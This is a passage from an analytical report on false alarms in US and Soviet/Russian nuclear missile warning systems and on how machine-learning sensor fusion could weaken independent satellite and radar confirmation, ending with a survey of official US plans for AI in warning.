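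On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false numbers returned. A software check installed after the first incident failed to stop them. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, although NORAD told the other posts almost at once that it had no confidence in the data.

Investigators blamed a faulty 46-cent integrated circuit. That explanation is plausible because the false numbers stopped when NORAD bypassed the circuit. Several laboratories ruled out the tarnish on its pins as the cause of the failure. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the circuit fail again in tests, according to the National Security Archive.

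### Why direct contact with the sensors mattered

At Thule and in the Soviet alarm of 1983, the false report came from one kind of sensor, so another kind could in principle have exposed it. The failures of 1979 and 1980, however, occurred at the stage where NORAD had already combined the sensors' data. The device that failed in June 1980 assembled the counts of both submarine-launched and intercontinental missiles, and one of its errors reached SAC as a radar report, although the radars had detected nothing. It could just as easily have altered a satellite count, which would have looked like confirmation from a second kind of sensor. Barrett likewise distinguishes errors in one kind of sensor from false alarms that arise outside the sensors.

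The officers in these incidents could still check the warnings against sensor data because SAC and the Pentagon received the satellite and coastal radar data directly. When SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles reported by the northern radars, its officers could compare that number with the satellite data, but they had to ask NORAD what the radars had detected.

Asking NORAD worked well in June 1980, when its own screen showed no attack. It would have been a poor check in the first minute of the November 1979 alarm, when NORAD's screen was showing the simulated attack. A useful check has to use data from upstream of the error, and officers in the middle of an alarm don't know where the error entered. This is a strong reason to contact the sensor site, or look at its raw data, instead of asking another command post for its conclusion.

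The June errors were also unusually easy to recognise. A random fault produced impossible sequences and different numbers on different screens, which were two of the officers' three reasons for disbelieving the warnings. The simulated attack in November was designed to look realistic, and every post received the same one. Only the third check, comparing the warning with the sensors, would have worked equally well in both cases.

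That comparison also depended on the sensors detecting no launches at the time. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued that the same alarms could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. A satellite would then have correctly detected a launch while a computer displayed a false attack, and an officer in a hurry might have taken the real launch as confirmation of the attack. Carefully comparing launch points and missile numbers should distinguish the two, but this takes time.

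### Real rockets that were not attacks

Two incidents can't be classified simply as sensor faults or computer faults. One was the Kuril Islands alarm of March 1980, when the launches were real, so a second kind of sensor would only have confirmed them.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a research rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Barrett writes that the rocket apparently resembled a submarine-launched missile. Norway had given notice of the launch, but by most accounts the radar crews did not receive it. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who was reportedly handed the case used to communicate with Russia's nuclear forces. It ended when the rocket proved to be heading away from Russia.

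The alarm would have been more convincing if a satellite had detected the Norwegian rocket's plume. Russian officers were less reassured by the small number of rockets than Petrov had been, because they apparently feared that the electromagnetic pulse from a single warhead exploding at high altitude could disable their electronics before a larger attack. Barrett expects similar ambiguity if the United States uses long-range missiles with conventional warheads, or as more countries acquire ballistic missiles.

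### The inquiries and the reforms

The official inquiries agreed on most of the facts but not on how dangerous the alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June incidents had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the false data correctly. However, GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) stated that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". Bowsher, the head of GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

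The disagreement is partly about what counts as close. The available accounts do not show anyone preparing to order a nuclear launch, so the senators were right about the immediate risk. But bomber crews started their engines twice in four days because of a random number, which supports GAO's concern about what might have followed in a crisis. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was also worried, and wrote to Carter after the November alarm that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

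The inquiries also disagreed about why NORAD's computers were so troublesome. Hart and Goldwater blamed slow procurement rules that treated missile warning computers and payroll machines alike. GAO found no evidence that these rules had caused the false alarms. It attributed the system's wider problems to divided management and to an order from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Air Force to use standard military computers, which could not meet NORAD's needs. Sagan thought that defence officials who blamed a cheap chip or a wrongly loaded tape were avoiding the question of how they had designed and run the system.

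The history of the test computer supports Sagan. Before November 1979, NORAD had recommended a separate computer for testing, but the request was refused for lack of money. Afterwards, the Air Force spent $16 million on a test centre in Colorado Springs, physically and electrically separate from Cheyenne Mountain, so that simulated attacks would no longer run on the live system.

Several changes after June 1980 dealt with outgoing messages. NORAD stopped testing its circuits with blank attack warnings and switched to messages that carried no missile counts. It installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts, an alarm that sounded if a real warning went out, and software that compared each outgoing message with the data used to create it. Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short code from the message and the receiver repeats the calculation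 to detect any changes in transit. These measures are effective against corrupted messages, but they would not have stopped the simulated attack of November 1979, because NORAD's equipment transmitted it accurately.

The reforms also changed the instructions for SAC's duty officer, who had previously had to alert the bomber force on any indication of an attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors first. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), lists a related rule that SAC would not change its posture until it had either sufficient confidence from NORAD or direct sensor data. The command posts also kept a voice line open at all times to identify false displays quickly.

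NORAD temporarily moved its warning messages to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. This removed the suspected fault, but Brown noted that some displays used for detailed attack assessment would be unavailable.

Progress was slower in the following years. Bowsher testified in 1985 that NORAD and the other three command centres still did not process data identically, so the same input could lead to different assessments. The Air Force had recognised this problem in 1980, but about half the differences remained. These differences weakened the new comparison at SAC, because an officer who saw two different results could not be sure that either was due to a fault. Identical software would remove this confusion, but any programming error would then affect both centres. The better remedy is to understand why the results differ and to keep the original sensor data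 available.

Bowsher also reported that if Cheyenne Mountain lost its commercial electricity, the system could be without power for five or six minutes. An uninterruptible supply was due by November 1985. Until then, one power cut could stop NORAD's computers from processing reports from either kind of sensor, so a missed warning could also result from a failure common to both. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that none of the wider modernisation's five programmes was operational after almost eight years of work.

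### What the record leaves out

Most of the detailed evidence comes from nine months in 1979 and 1980, when false alarms reached the press and Congress started asking questions. Before June 1980 NORAD did not record when computers or communications equipment generated false information. Its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that this might happen two or three times a year. In 1985 Bowsher said that "false events have not stopped", but gave no number in his public testimony. Blair later wrote that failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures. There is no published count over recent decades, so nobody outside the system can tell whether the reforms made false alarms rarer.

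Secrecy has also distorted the history of the known cases. In 2012 the National Security Archive posted Brown's memo of 7 June 1980, but officials had blacked out most of it, including the details of the 28 May alarm. A fuller copy has since become public. The Archive did not publish Odom's memos on the Mount Hebo alarm until March 2022, more than 42 years later. For the Soviet and Russian alarms, outsiders rely mainly on interviews, memoirs and press reports.

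Even the best-known story from the period has no certain date. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski was going to telephone Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive places the calls in November 1979, and Kimball places them on 3 June 1980. The June fault could produce only 2s and 0s, which fits the figure of 2,200 but not 250. Gates also mentions a wrongly loaded exercise tape, which points to November. He was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, so the story is weak evidence for the exact sequence of events on either date.

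There are too few cases to measure how often satellites and radars make the same mistake. Only three of the incidents in the table began with a false report from a sensor, and at Thule there was no second kind of sensor to check the report against. Even if the three were a fair sample and another kind of sensor had contradicted each one, the share of sensor errors that affect both kinds could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the share is below 5 per cent would take 59 independent sensor errors, none of them shared.

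## What machine learning does when it combines sensors

The officers who exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could compare NORAD's warnings with satellite and radar data because those data were still separate. Sensor fusion software may not keep them separate. Decision-level fusion produces a result for each type of sensor and combines the results in the last step, while feature-level fusion produces only one result.

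### Decision-level and feature-level fusion

A decision-level system for missile warning could use two neural networks, which are models with many adjustable numbers called weights. One network would take a series of infrared satellite images and produce a score for how strongly they indicate a launch, along with an estimated launch point and time. The other would do the same with radar echoes. During training, software compares each network's output with the correct answer for many examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The infrared network never receives radar data, so it learns to recognise a launch from infrared images alone.

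A final step matches the two outputs and combines them. Engineers might require each score to pass its own threshold, add the scores, or train a small model to weigh them.

Feature-level fusion merges the data earlier. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in BEVFusion, a well-established system for self-driving cars. The car carries cameras and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. An encoder, which is part of the network, turns the camera images into features, which are numbers that summarise patterns in the data. A second encoder does the same for the laser measurements. The software places both sets of features on one overhead map of the surroundings and stacks them. A shared network then processes the stack and lists the objects and their positions.

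Joint training adjusts the encoders and the shared network together to reduce the error in that final list. It does not require either encoder to produce features good enough to detect an object without the other encoder.

*Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV Classification Based on Feature Maps* (2024) looks for drones with sensors closer to those of missile warning: a thermal camera, an optical camera and a radar. Each sensor has its own network, already trained to detect flying objects. A fusion network takes features from all three and outputs either "UAV" or "No UAV". The separate networks can still produce their own results, but the fused output doesn't include them.

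The usual names for types of sensor fusion don't reliably show whether each sensor reaches its own verdict. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides systems into early, mid-level and late fusion, according to how long the sensors' data stay separate. Its example of late fusion is not decision-level fusion, despite the name, because it merges features from two encoders and neither sensor reaches its own verdict.

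### One score from two sensors

A worked example shows how a single score can leave out information. It uses the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. Positive values are evidence for an attack, negative values are evidence against one, and zero is no evidence either way. The ordinary sensor report in the earlier examples, with a likelihood ratio of 950, scores about +6.9.

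Suppose the software raises an alarm when the total reaches 10. A satellite detects something very like a large missile launch, which contributes +14. A radar that should have the missile in view by now detects nothing, which contributes −3. The total is 11, so the software raises the alarm even though the radar detected nothing.

Other combinations give the same total or a similar one:

| Satellite | Radar | Total | Alarm | What the radar contributed |
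|---|---|---|---|---|
| +14 | −3 | 11 | Yes | It had coverage and detected nothing |
| +11 | 0 | 11 | Yes | The missile was still below its horizon |
| +5.5 | +5.5 | 11 | Yes | It supported the satellite |
| +6 | +3 | 9 | No | It supported the satellite, but weakly |

An officer who sees only "11" can't tell the first three cases apart. In the fourth case, both sensors point to an attack, but there is no alarm.

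Raising the alarm in the first case can still be sound. If both values are correct and the reports are conditionally independent, adding them is the right way to use the evidence, and ignoring the satellite because the radar disagreed would discard good evidence. A total of 11 multiplies the odds of an attack by about 60,000. That gives a probability of about 6 per cent if the prior is one in a million, and about 86 per cent if it is one in 10,000, as in the earlier crisis example.

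But it is not dual phenomenology, because only one kind of sensor has detected a launch. The sum lets one very strong report make up for the lack of a second.

This matters more because nobody can check the +14. That value means the satellite's reading is about 1.2 million times as likely during an attack as at other times, so without an attack it should occur in about one half-hour in 1.2 million, or once in roughly 70 years. No satellite network has a long enough record to confirm that, so the value must be extrapolated from a model. Suppose a harmless event the designers never considered produces the same reading once in 100,000 half-hours, or about every six years. The satellite's contribution should then be at most +11.5, which lowers the total to 8.5, and there should have been no alarm. The two-sensor rule guards against this kind of error by limiting how much one sensor's report can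 count, however strong it appears.

A decision-level system produces the +14 and the −3 before adding them, so designers can display both or require both to be positive. If they use only the sum, they lose the two separate confirmations, as they would with a single model. In a feature-level system, the effect of the satellite data can depend on the radar data, so there may be no unique way to divide the 11 between the two sensors.

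### Relying on the easier sensor

Joint training can also leave one sensor with almost no influence. Suppose the plume's brightness alone gives the right answer in nearly all the training examples. The error soon becomes small, so further training barely changes the radar encoder, even if the radar data contain just as much information.

Experiments in 2020 found that a network trained on several kinds of input could do worse than the best network trained on one. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) gave a mathematical explanation in *Modality Competition*. They proved that, for a simplified kind of data, joint training leads the network to use only some of its inputs. Which inputs the network uses depends partly on how well each happens to match the encoders' random starting weights.

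They also trained a network to classify products from pictures and text, then tested separately what each encoder had learned. The jointly trained picture encoder had zero accuracy on some classes that a picture-only network could recognise.

The network in their proof scores each class by adding a part from one input to a part from the other, the same form as the satellite and radar sum above. Having a separate number for each sensor therefore isn't enough if the two parts were trained together, because the radar part may have learned very little. The role of the random starting values also suggests that retraining the same software could change which sensor matters.

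*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation for why models ignore an input. The shared layers have limited capacity, so a single neuron often carries features from more than one input. If it combines useful features from one input with noise from another, training can't remove the noise without also losing the useful features. The noisy input then contributes less and less. In the paper's simplified theory, at least half of the neurons mix features when there are two inputs of equal size, and at least 80 per cent do when there are five.

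The main experiments used hospital records to predict whether patients would die or be readmitted. The researchers compared the encoder for the input that the combined model ignored with an identical encoder that had also trained directly on the task. The features from the ignored encoder gave worse predictions, and the gap grew as the researchers added inputs.

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, tested object detectors for self-driving cars on nuScenes, a collection of street scenes from Boston and Singapore. Their main measure runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed objects and false detections. With both sensors working, seven standard camera-lidar systems scored 67 to 71. Without cameras, they scored 56 to 62. Without lidar, none scored more than 0.1, although the cameras were working.

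The images still contained plenty of information, since a camera-only detector in the same study scored 32.6, but the combined systems had not learned to use it without the lidar. Part of the collapse probably happened because the models had never had to process an empty lidar channel. The result is no less important for dual phenomenology, because a sensor can't provide separate confirmation if its data are useless without the other sensor.

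Systems that combine cameras with radar can show the opposite pattern, relying more on the cameras. Zhou and colleagues disturbed one sensor's data at a time in five such systems. Disturbing the camera images badly damaged both object detection and distance estimates, while disturbing the radar data had much smaller effects, especially on object detection. They attribute the difference to the systems' heavy dependence on detailed camera features and to filters that discard or reduce doubtful radar measurements.

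The small effect of bad radar data may be a strength in a car, but in a warning system it would be a reason to worry, because correct radar data may also have little effect on the score. Ordinary accuracy figures would not reveal this problem. *MissBench* (2026), a set of tests for software that recognises emotions, warns that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in which input dominates.

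### When one input changes how the model reads another

Even a model that uses both sensors may not use each one's data independently. Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, trained models on text and images together, then removed the images and compared the models' performance with that of models trained on text alone. The jointly trained models were worse at using the text in 26 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset tested.

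Removing the images lowered the jointly trained models' scores by an average of 4.74 points on a 100-point scale, but the drop ranged from 0.08 to 20.29 points. It tended to be larger in models that use cross-attention, in which features from one input determine which parts of the other the model uses.

To find out why, Sui and colleagues used the weights in each layer to identify the patterns it responds to most strongly, then measured how far these had shifted from the patterns in the text-only model. In the layers that combine the inputs, the shift had a correlation of 0.91 with the loss in performance from removing images. When they edited one layer to move it back towards the text-only model, performance without images improved and performance with both inputs stayed about the same, which makes it more likely that the shift causes the loss.

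A shared layer can create a different kind of dependence from those described in earlier sections. Even if a satellite and a radar have physically unrelated errors, the layer can make the model's reading of a plume depend on what the radar has detected. Cueing has a similar effect when it changes a radar's threshold, but engineers can write down the new threshold and measure its effect. In a large network, the adjustment is spread across many weights.

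Adding a faulty sensor can also make a system perform worse than the better sensor alone. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated snow, a lidar-only detector scored 11.9 at the second-highest severity, while seven standard systems that combined lidar with cameras scored between 6.4 and 7.6. The snow degraded both sensors, but a camera-only detector scored zero, so adding the cameras apparently made detection worse. In the heaviest rain, four of the seven combined systems scored below the lidar-only detector and three scored slightly above it.

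*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026), on robot vision, reports a similar pattern in software that labels every part of a scene. Sensor failures and calibration drift reduced the scores of leading systems by 5 to 16 percentage points. One design estimates how reliable the camera data are and gives them less weight when they look doubtful. It lost only 1.2 points when a sensor failed.

Faults in alignment are harder to notice because each sensor still appears healthy. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that fusion software often assumes that sensors degrade independently and that their measurements agree. A calibration error breaks the second assumption by shifting one sensor's data relative to the other's. Delays and frozen images can break both assumptions before fusion begins. A missile warning system also needs aligned sensors because it must place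 a satellite's line of sight and a radar's track in the same coordinate system.

### Learning from the same simulated attacks

Separate networks can also share errors if they learn from the same examples. Nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack on North America, so any model trained to recognise one has to learn from simulations, supplemented by test launches. Tests supply real plumes and radar echoes, but usually from one or a few missiles at a time on known ranges.

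Sensor researchers already use simulation to fill such gaps. One experiment in *Robust Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion* (2019) used real telescope images, but there were no radar measurements of the same events. The researchers simulated the radar signals and paired each second of radar with two images. This is a reasonable way to test a method, but the relationship between the two sensors then depends partly on assumptions built into the simulator.

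A simulated missile attack would have the same weakness on a larger scale. The simulator starts with an assumed missile, trajectory and raid size, then calculates both the plume the satellite should detect and the echo the radar should receive. If the assumed trajectory is wrong, both sets of training data reflect the same error. Two networks trained on them might both miss an unusual attack, or both give a harmless space launch a high score because it resembles the simulated missiles. This can happen even if neither network receives the other sensor's data, so decision-level fusion doesn't prevent it.

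Another risk arises if the attacks in the training data are simulated and the harmless events are real. A network can then tell the two apart by signs of simulation, such as noise that is too regular, instead of signs of an attack. It would do well on test data made in the same way, but might give a low score to a real attack. It might also give a very high score to exercise data that reached the live system, as some did at NORAD in November 1979. Testing the network on real test launches and on harmless events from the same simulator as the attacks would help to expose this shortcut.

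Measurements of how often separately trained networks fail together come mostly from fields other than missile warning. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concludes from tests on image recognition that engineers can't assume networks will fail independently, even when they use different sources of data. The researchers add that their findings do not directly apply to sensors that differ physically, such as cameras and radar, which limits what the findings show about combining satellites and radars.

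AI-written software is a more distant comparison. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested whether voting among several AI-written versions of a program could remove errors. Voting produced less than half the gain it would have if the versions had failed independently. All 12 AI models did better in three-version groups with other models than with copies of themselves, but even the best mixed group did not beat the strongest single model.

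These results don't show what share of errors satellites and radars would have in common. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), another empirical study of shared failures, leaves mathematical limits on such correlations to future work, even for simple models. As the earlier calculation showed, even a small share of common errors removes most of the benefit of a second sensor. Using the same simulator for both networks could increase that share, even if the satellite and radar hardware have nothing in common.

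### Training that keeps each sensor useful

These problems can be avoided. Several groups have built systems that combine sensors and still work when one fails, often with no loss of accuracy when both work.

The simplest method is to remove one sensor at random during training, so that the model has to learn from the other. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a camera-lidar system trained this way, which kept 85 per cent of its normal score without cameras and 67 per cent without lidar. Essl and colleagues trained the shared part of their network on a mixture of camera-only, lidar-only and combined data. When one sensor is missing, their system skips the fusion step and passes the other sensor's features straight on.

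Zhang and colleagues found that random removal wasn't enough for BEVFusion. It raised the score without lidar from zero to only 12.1 and lowered the score with both sensors from 66.9 to 56.1. Their design, Grace-BEV, adds a camera path that doesn't use lidar. They train this path first, then teach the rest of the system to combine it with the lidar data, and finally adjust everything together.

| System | Both sensors | Cameras only | Lidar only |
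|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion, as tested by Essl and colleagues | 66.9 | 1.1 | 56.4 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 20.0 | 64.5 |
| BEVFusion, as tested by Zhang and colleagues | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| The same system with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |

The camera path in Grace-BEV increased processing time only from 40.76 to 40.81 milliseconds, and accuracy with both sensors improved. But the order of training was essential. Without lidar, the same design scored only 4.8 when Zhang and colleagues trained it all at once, and 5.2 when they never removed the lidar during training. A diagram with two separate paths is therefore weak evidence that both paths work.

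Other designs keep three complete paths. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sends each candidate object to one of three detectors, which use camera features, lidar features or both. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in which each path is trained to detect objects by itself. That system scored 71.1 on clean nuScenes data, compared with 70.4 for the best earlier system in the paper's comparison, so keeping the sensors separate evidently doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

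These systems are good evidence that a model can preserve each sensor's contribution, but they use those contributions to choose the best available answer. The software sends each object down one of three paths, so the other two produce no result for it. One reliable answer about whether a pedestrian is ahead is enough for a car. A missile warning system would have to run the satellite and radar paths for every event and report both results.

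It would also have to make the results comparable. Park and colleagues warn that when separate detectors produce their own confidence scores, a worse prediction may have the higher score. In the earlier example, adding +14 and −3 makes sense only if each network's numbers accurately measure what they are supposed to measure. The internal weighting in Grace-BEV isn't a substitute for checking this. When the lidar fails completely, the average weight on the lidar-guided camera path falls only from 0.81 to 0.49, and Zhang and colleagues say the weight is not a calibrated estimate of the sensor's reliability.

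Some methods for coping with a missing sensor would weaken dual phenomenology. Chaudhuri and colleagues prevent collapse by training the encoders to produce features so similar that another network can't tell which input they came from. If an input is missing, they replace its features with those of the most similar available input. This raised a standard measure of accuracy in predicting hospital deaths from 0.824 to 0.853, averaged over several rates of missing data. In a warning system, the same method could fill a gap in the radar data with features derived from the satellite, which would count one observation twice. *Perception Beyond the Visible* also describes a model that reconstructs missing features from the remaining sensors. Such methods improve predictions by using what the sensors have in common, but confirmation requires independent evidence from each sensor.

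Other methods adjust how fast the model learns from each input. *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation* (2023) does this and also measures competition between inputs, by estimating how each would behave in the model without it. Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, doubt that such methods bring much improvement. They rebuilt 19 fusion methods and tested them on nine datasets under the same conditions. For OGM-GE, a well-known balancing method, they estimated a 77 per cent probability that a simple baseline was better by more than one percentage point, and only a 6 per cent probability of the reverse. The baseline was only slightly more likely to beat the best single input than to lose to it.

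But Rheude and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether each input kept its own influence. A balancing method that leaves accuracy unchanged could still help if it preserves a usable radar verdict.

*MuteBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring separation. It compares six designs on nine datasets, mostly from medical and wearable sensors, with some of the inputs missing. Designs that process each channel independently, or keep shared and sensor-specific features apart, generally lost less accuracy. Designs that divide the work among specialised sub-networks lost the most in 16 of 18 comparisons. But the three-path car systems also use specialised sub-networks and cope well with failures, so each system needs its own test because the general type of design is not enough to predict how well it will cope.

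### Where fusion reduces false alarms

Combining sensors usually gives better results than using one alone when both are healthy, which is the strongest reason to do it. In results compiled by Zhao and colleagues, adding cameras to one lidar-only detector raised its nuScenes score from 65.1 to 67.5. The score penalises both false detections and missed objects, so a warning system without any fusion might give up some protection against both errors.

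Hospitals have an especially clear need to combine sensors. Nearly nine in ten heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care are false, according to earlier studies cited in *Role of a Deep‐Learning Based Convolutional Neural Network Model* (Khanolkar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026). Staff become less responsive to alarms as a result. Khanolkar and colleagues built a network that uses several raw signals from the patient to classify alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, as true or false. A loose electrode can make an electrocardiogram look like an emergency while the patient's pulse remains normal, so a model with both signals has a good chance of detecting the error.

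*Single-modal and multi-modal false arrhythmia alarm reduction* describes a 2015 international challenge in which researchers tried to reduce false alarms without suppressing true ones. Hospitals can measure both results because they have many examples of true and false alarms. Missile warning has many harmless events but no real attacks. Testing on past events could show that a fused model rejects more solar reflections, but not whether it has also begun to reject attacks.

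The search for gravitational waves is a closer parallel, because the events are rare and scientists expect more than one detector to register them. These waves are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as the merger of two black holes. *From One to Many* (Schäfer, 2021) applied one neural network separately to data from two observatories and then looked for detections that coincided in time. With one detector, the network had 91.5 per cent of the sensitivity of the standard method, which compares the data with calculated signals. With two, it had 83.9 per cent. Simple networks given the data from both detectors together did no better than the separate approach.

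The standard method still did better than any of these networks, so the experiment doesn't prove that detectors can be kept separate without losing performance. But separate outputs have a major advantage for measuring false alarms. Scientists can shift one detector's data in time relative to the other's, so that no real wave can produce a match. Every match is then a false coincidence, and many different shifts provide a large sample. Combining sensors in one channel creates a general problem, which *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes for automated vehicles. When one channel combines cameras, radar and lidar, there is "no independence between the sensing subsystems".

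A decision-level missile warning system could do the same by comparing satellite reports from one day with radar reports from another. This would measure how often unrelated false reports match by chance. It would not reveal common causes, because comparing different days also separates two false reports that a single fault produced at the same moment. In the earlier example with 5 per cent shared errors, chance matches were the smaller part of the risk.

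Using the same network for both detectors is another possible cause of shared errors. In one entry to *MLGWSC-1* (2022), a competition between search methods, researchers trained one network with noise from the observatory at Hanford in Washington State and applied it to both detectors. Satellites and radars produce such different data that they would need different networks, so they would not share errors for this reason.

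### How far the results apply to missile warning

Researchers have found overreliance on one input in models trained on images and text, on hospital records, and on camera data combined with lidar or radar. This happens because a shared model is trained to reduce one final error. The same mechanism probably applies to missile warning, since there is no obvious reason infrared and radar data would be an exception. But these studies can't be used to predict whether a fused warning model would rely mainly on its satellites or its radars, because lidar dominated cameras in one set of experiments and cameras dominated radar in another.

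The numbers do not apply to missile warning either. A detector that scores zero on nuScenes has failed at ordinary street scenes, which does not show that a warning system would miss an attack. Most of the sensor-loss tests also measure how well a model finds real objects with poor data. For missile warning, it matters more how often a fused model reports an attack when there is none, and hardly any of these experiments measure such false alarms for rare events. The nuScenes dataset has 1.4 million labelled boxes around objects, while a missile warning dataset would have no examples of real attacks.

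The car systems process millions of measurements through many shared layers, but a warning system might combine only a few numbers from each sensor, such as launch point, time, heading and signal strength. Engineers could then use a simple formula and inspect each sensor's contribution directly. Hidden interactions would be much less of a concern than in a large network, but the problems of the single score and the simulated attacks would remain.

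Missing sensor data is a more routine problem in missile warning than in driving. A car normally receives camera and lidar data at the same time, and losing either is a fault. In missile warning, radar normally detects the missile minutes after the satellites do, so a fused model would have to work without radar data at the start of an attack even if all the equipment were working. Tests in which researchers remove an input are therefore closer to normal operation for missile warning than for cars.

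In those tests, Zhang and colleagues represent a failed lidar as an empty set of measurements. A warning system would have to handle empty sets differently. In the single-score example, an empty set from a radar should contribute −3 if the radar had the missile's path in view, but zero if the radar had failed or the missile was still below its horizon. A model that receives the same blank input in all three cases can't tell them apart, so it needs the radar's coverage and condition as separate inputs.

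## Machine learning in American, Chinese and Russian missile warning

The commanders of US nuclear and space forces have told Congress that they want more artificial intelligence (AI), but their testimony from 2025 and 2026 does not describe a trained model that combines infrared and radar data into a single assessment of a possible attack. The evidence about China comes mostly from research papers, and the main published account of how Russian officers weigh data from the two kinds of sensor predates modern machine learning. In all three countries, it is easy to confuse what the military operates with what officials want or outsiders expect.

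### Fusion already in use in the United States

The US missile warning system has used software to merge satellite reports since at least 1985. Today the 11th Space Warning Squadron, a Space Force unit in Colorado, combines data from several infrared sources, and the ground software for the new satellites will do the same. Combining infrared data could spread an infrared error more widely, but it does not affect the radars' reports.

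Satellite and radar data are combined further along the chain. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), an introduction for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes software that correlates satellite detections with radar tracks to filter out false alarms. This is compatible with the two-sensor rule, which depends on such matching. The paper also says that ITW/AA "rapidly converges all raw feeds", which, taken literally, suggests feature-level fusion. The wording is probably not meant that literally, because in older accounts the sensor sites process their own data before they send a report.

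According to the same introduction, the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent kinds of sensor detect a threat. This matches the older accounts of a high-confidence warning but not of the first alert, since according to Marsh's thesis a single satellite detection can start the first conference.

In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes the existing warning system as semi-automated and writes that AI could improve how the system processes, verifies and presents information.

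Developers now have far more real launches for training such a model than they had in the Cold War. *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command* (Whiting, 2026) reports that the command's sensors detected and tracked more than 6,000 missile launches in 2025, or about 16 a day. Some came in large salvos, as when Iran fired over 500 ballistic missiles at Israel in a 12-day war. An infrared network could be trained on these plumes instead of mainly on data from simulations and test ranges.

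The warning radars gained much less data than the satellites. Missiles fired from Iran at Israel never rise above the horizon of the radars in Greenland or England, although the mobile radars that the United States uses for missile defence may have tracked many of them. A model trained on satellite and warning-radar data together would therefore have plenty of real examples from the satellites but few from the radars, and could easily end up relying on the satellites.

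### What American officials plan

General Anthony Cotton, who then led STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He divided nuclear command and control into systems that detect, decide and direct, and placed radars, satellites and intelligence sources under "detect". He did not say which of the three AI would serve first. He spoke of "opportunities" to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in nuclear systems, which suggests that most of the work was still to be done. The closest he came to naming a specific use was cybersecurity, where AI would help to detect and respond to intrusions into the network but would not merge sensor data.

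Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told an intelligence conference that space-based sensors and intelligence sources must be fused to detect threats better, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He also said that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in adopting new technologies, partly because agencies keep their data to themselves.

Correll's proposal would combine satellite data with intelligence and leave the radar report separate. But officers could count the same intelligence twice unless they knew how much it contributed to the model's score.

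Space Command's plans are broader and vaguer. Whiting wrote that the command had strengthened its "data-fusion, artificial intelligence, and machine learning" capabilities and would "aggressively operationalize" AI. Both remarks come from passages about commanding forces and coordinating their effects, so they may have little to do with deciding whether an attack is real. The command has also started to use a system called ATLAS, which combines sensor data on objects in orbit. ATLAS does not issue missile warnings, but a more complete catalogue of orbiting objects would help officers tell a falling rocket body from a missile.

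Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, gives engineers the strongest reason to merge infrared and radar data. An interceptor needs one accurate track to aim at, and combining data from every sensor that can detect the target will usually produce the best track. Whiting describes Golden Dome as a shield that will detect, track and defeat missiles with the help of new sensors and interceptors in space. Space Command also oversees several radars built for missile defence. Whiting does not describe the command software, so the need to merge the data is an inference from what the system must do.

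Merging satellite and radar data makes sense for interception, because firing an interceptor at a false track wastes an expensive weapon but does not start a nuclear war. But if the same merged track reached NORAD as evidence of an attack, an officer might mistake it for independent radar confirmation of the satellite report, even though the satellite's data had helped produce it.

According to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, the Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2026 contained a requirement to speed up an AI platform that would fuse information from missile defence systems to detect threats and provide early warning. Congress left the requirement out of the final law, but the Pentagon could still build such a platform without it.

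Whiting warns that China is developing a system that would put a warhead on a partial orbit and bring it in from any direction, avoiding the early-warning radars. The United States might then have only infrared evidence for much of the flight. Better fusion of satellite data would improve that evidence but would not replace the missing radar report.

| Project or statement | Status | What it combines |
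|---|---|---|
| Merged satellite reports in 1985 | In use | Infrared with infrared |
| 11th Space Warning Squadron | In use | Infrared with infrared |
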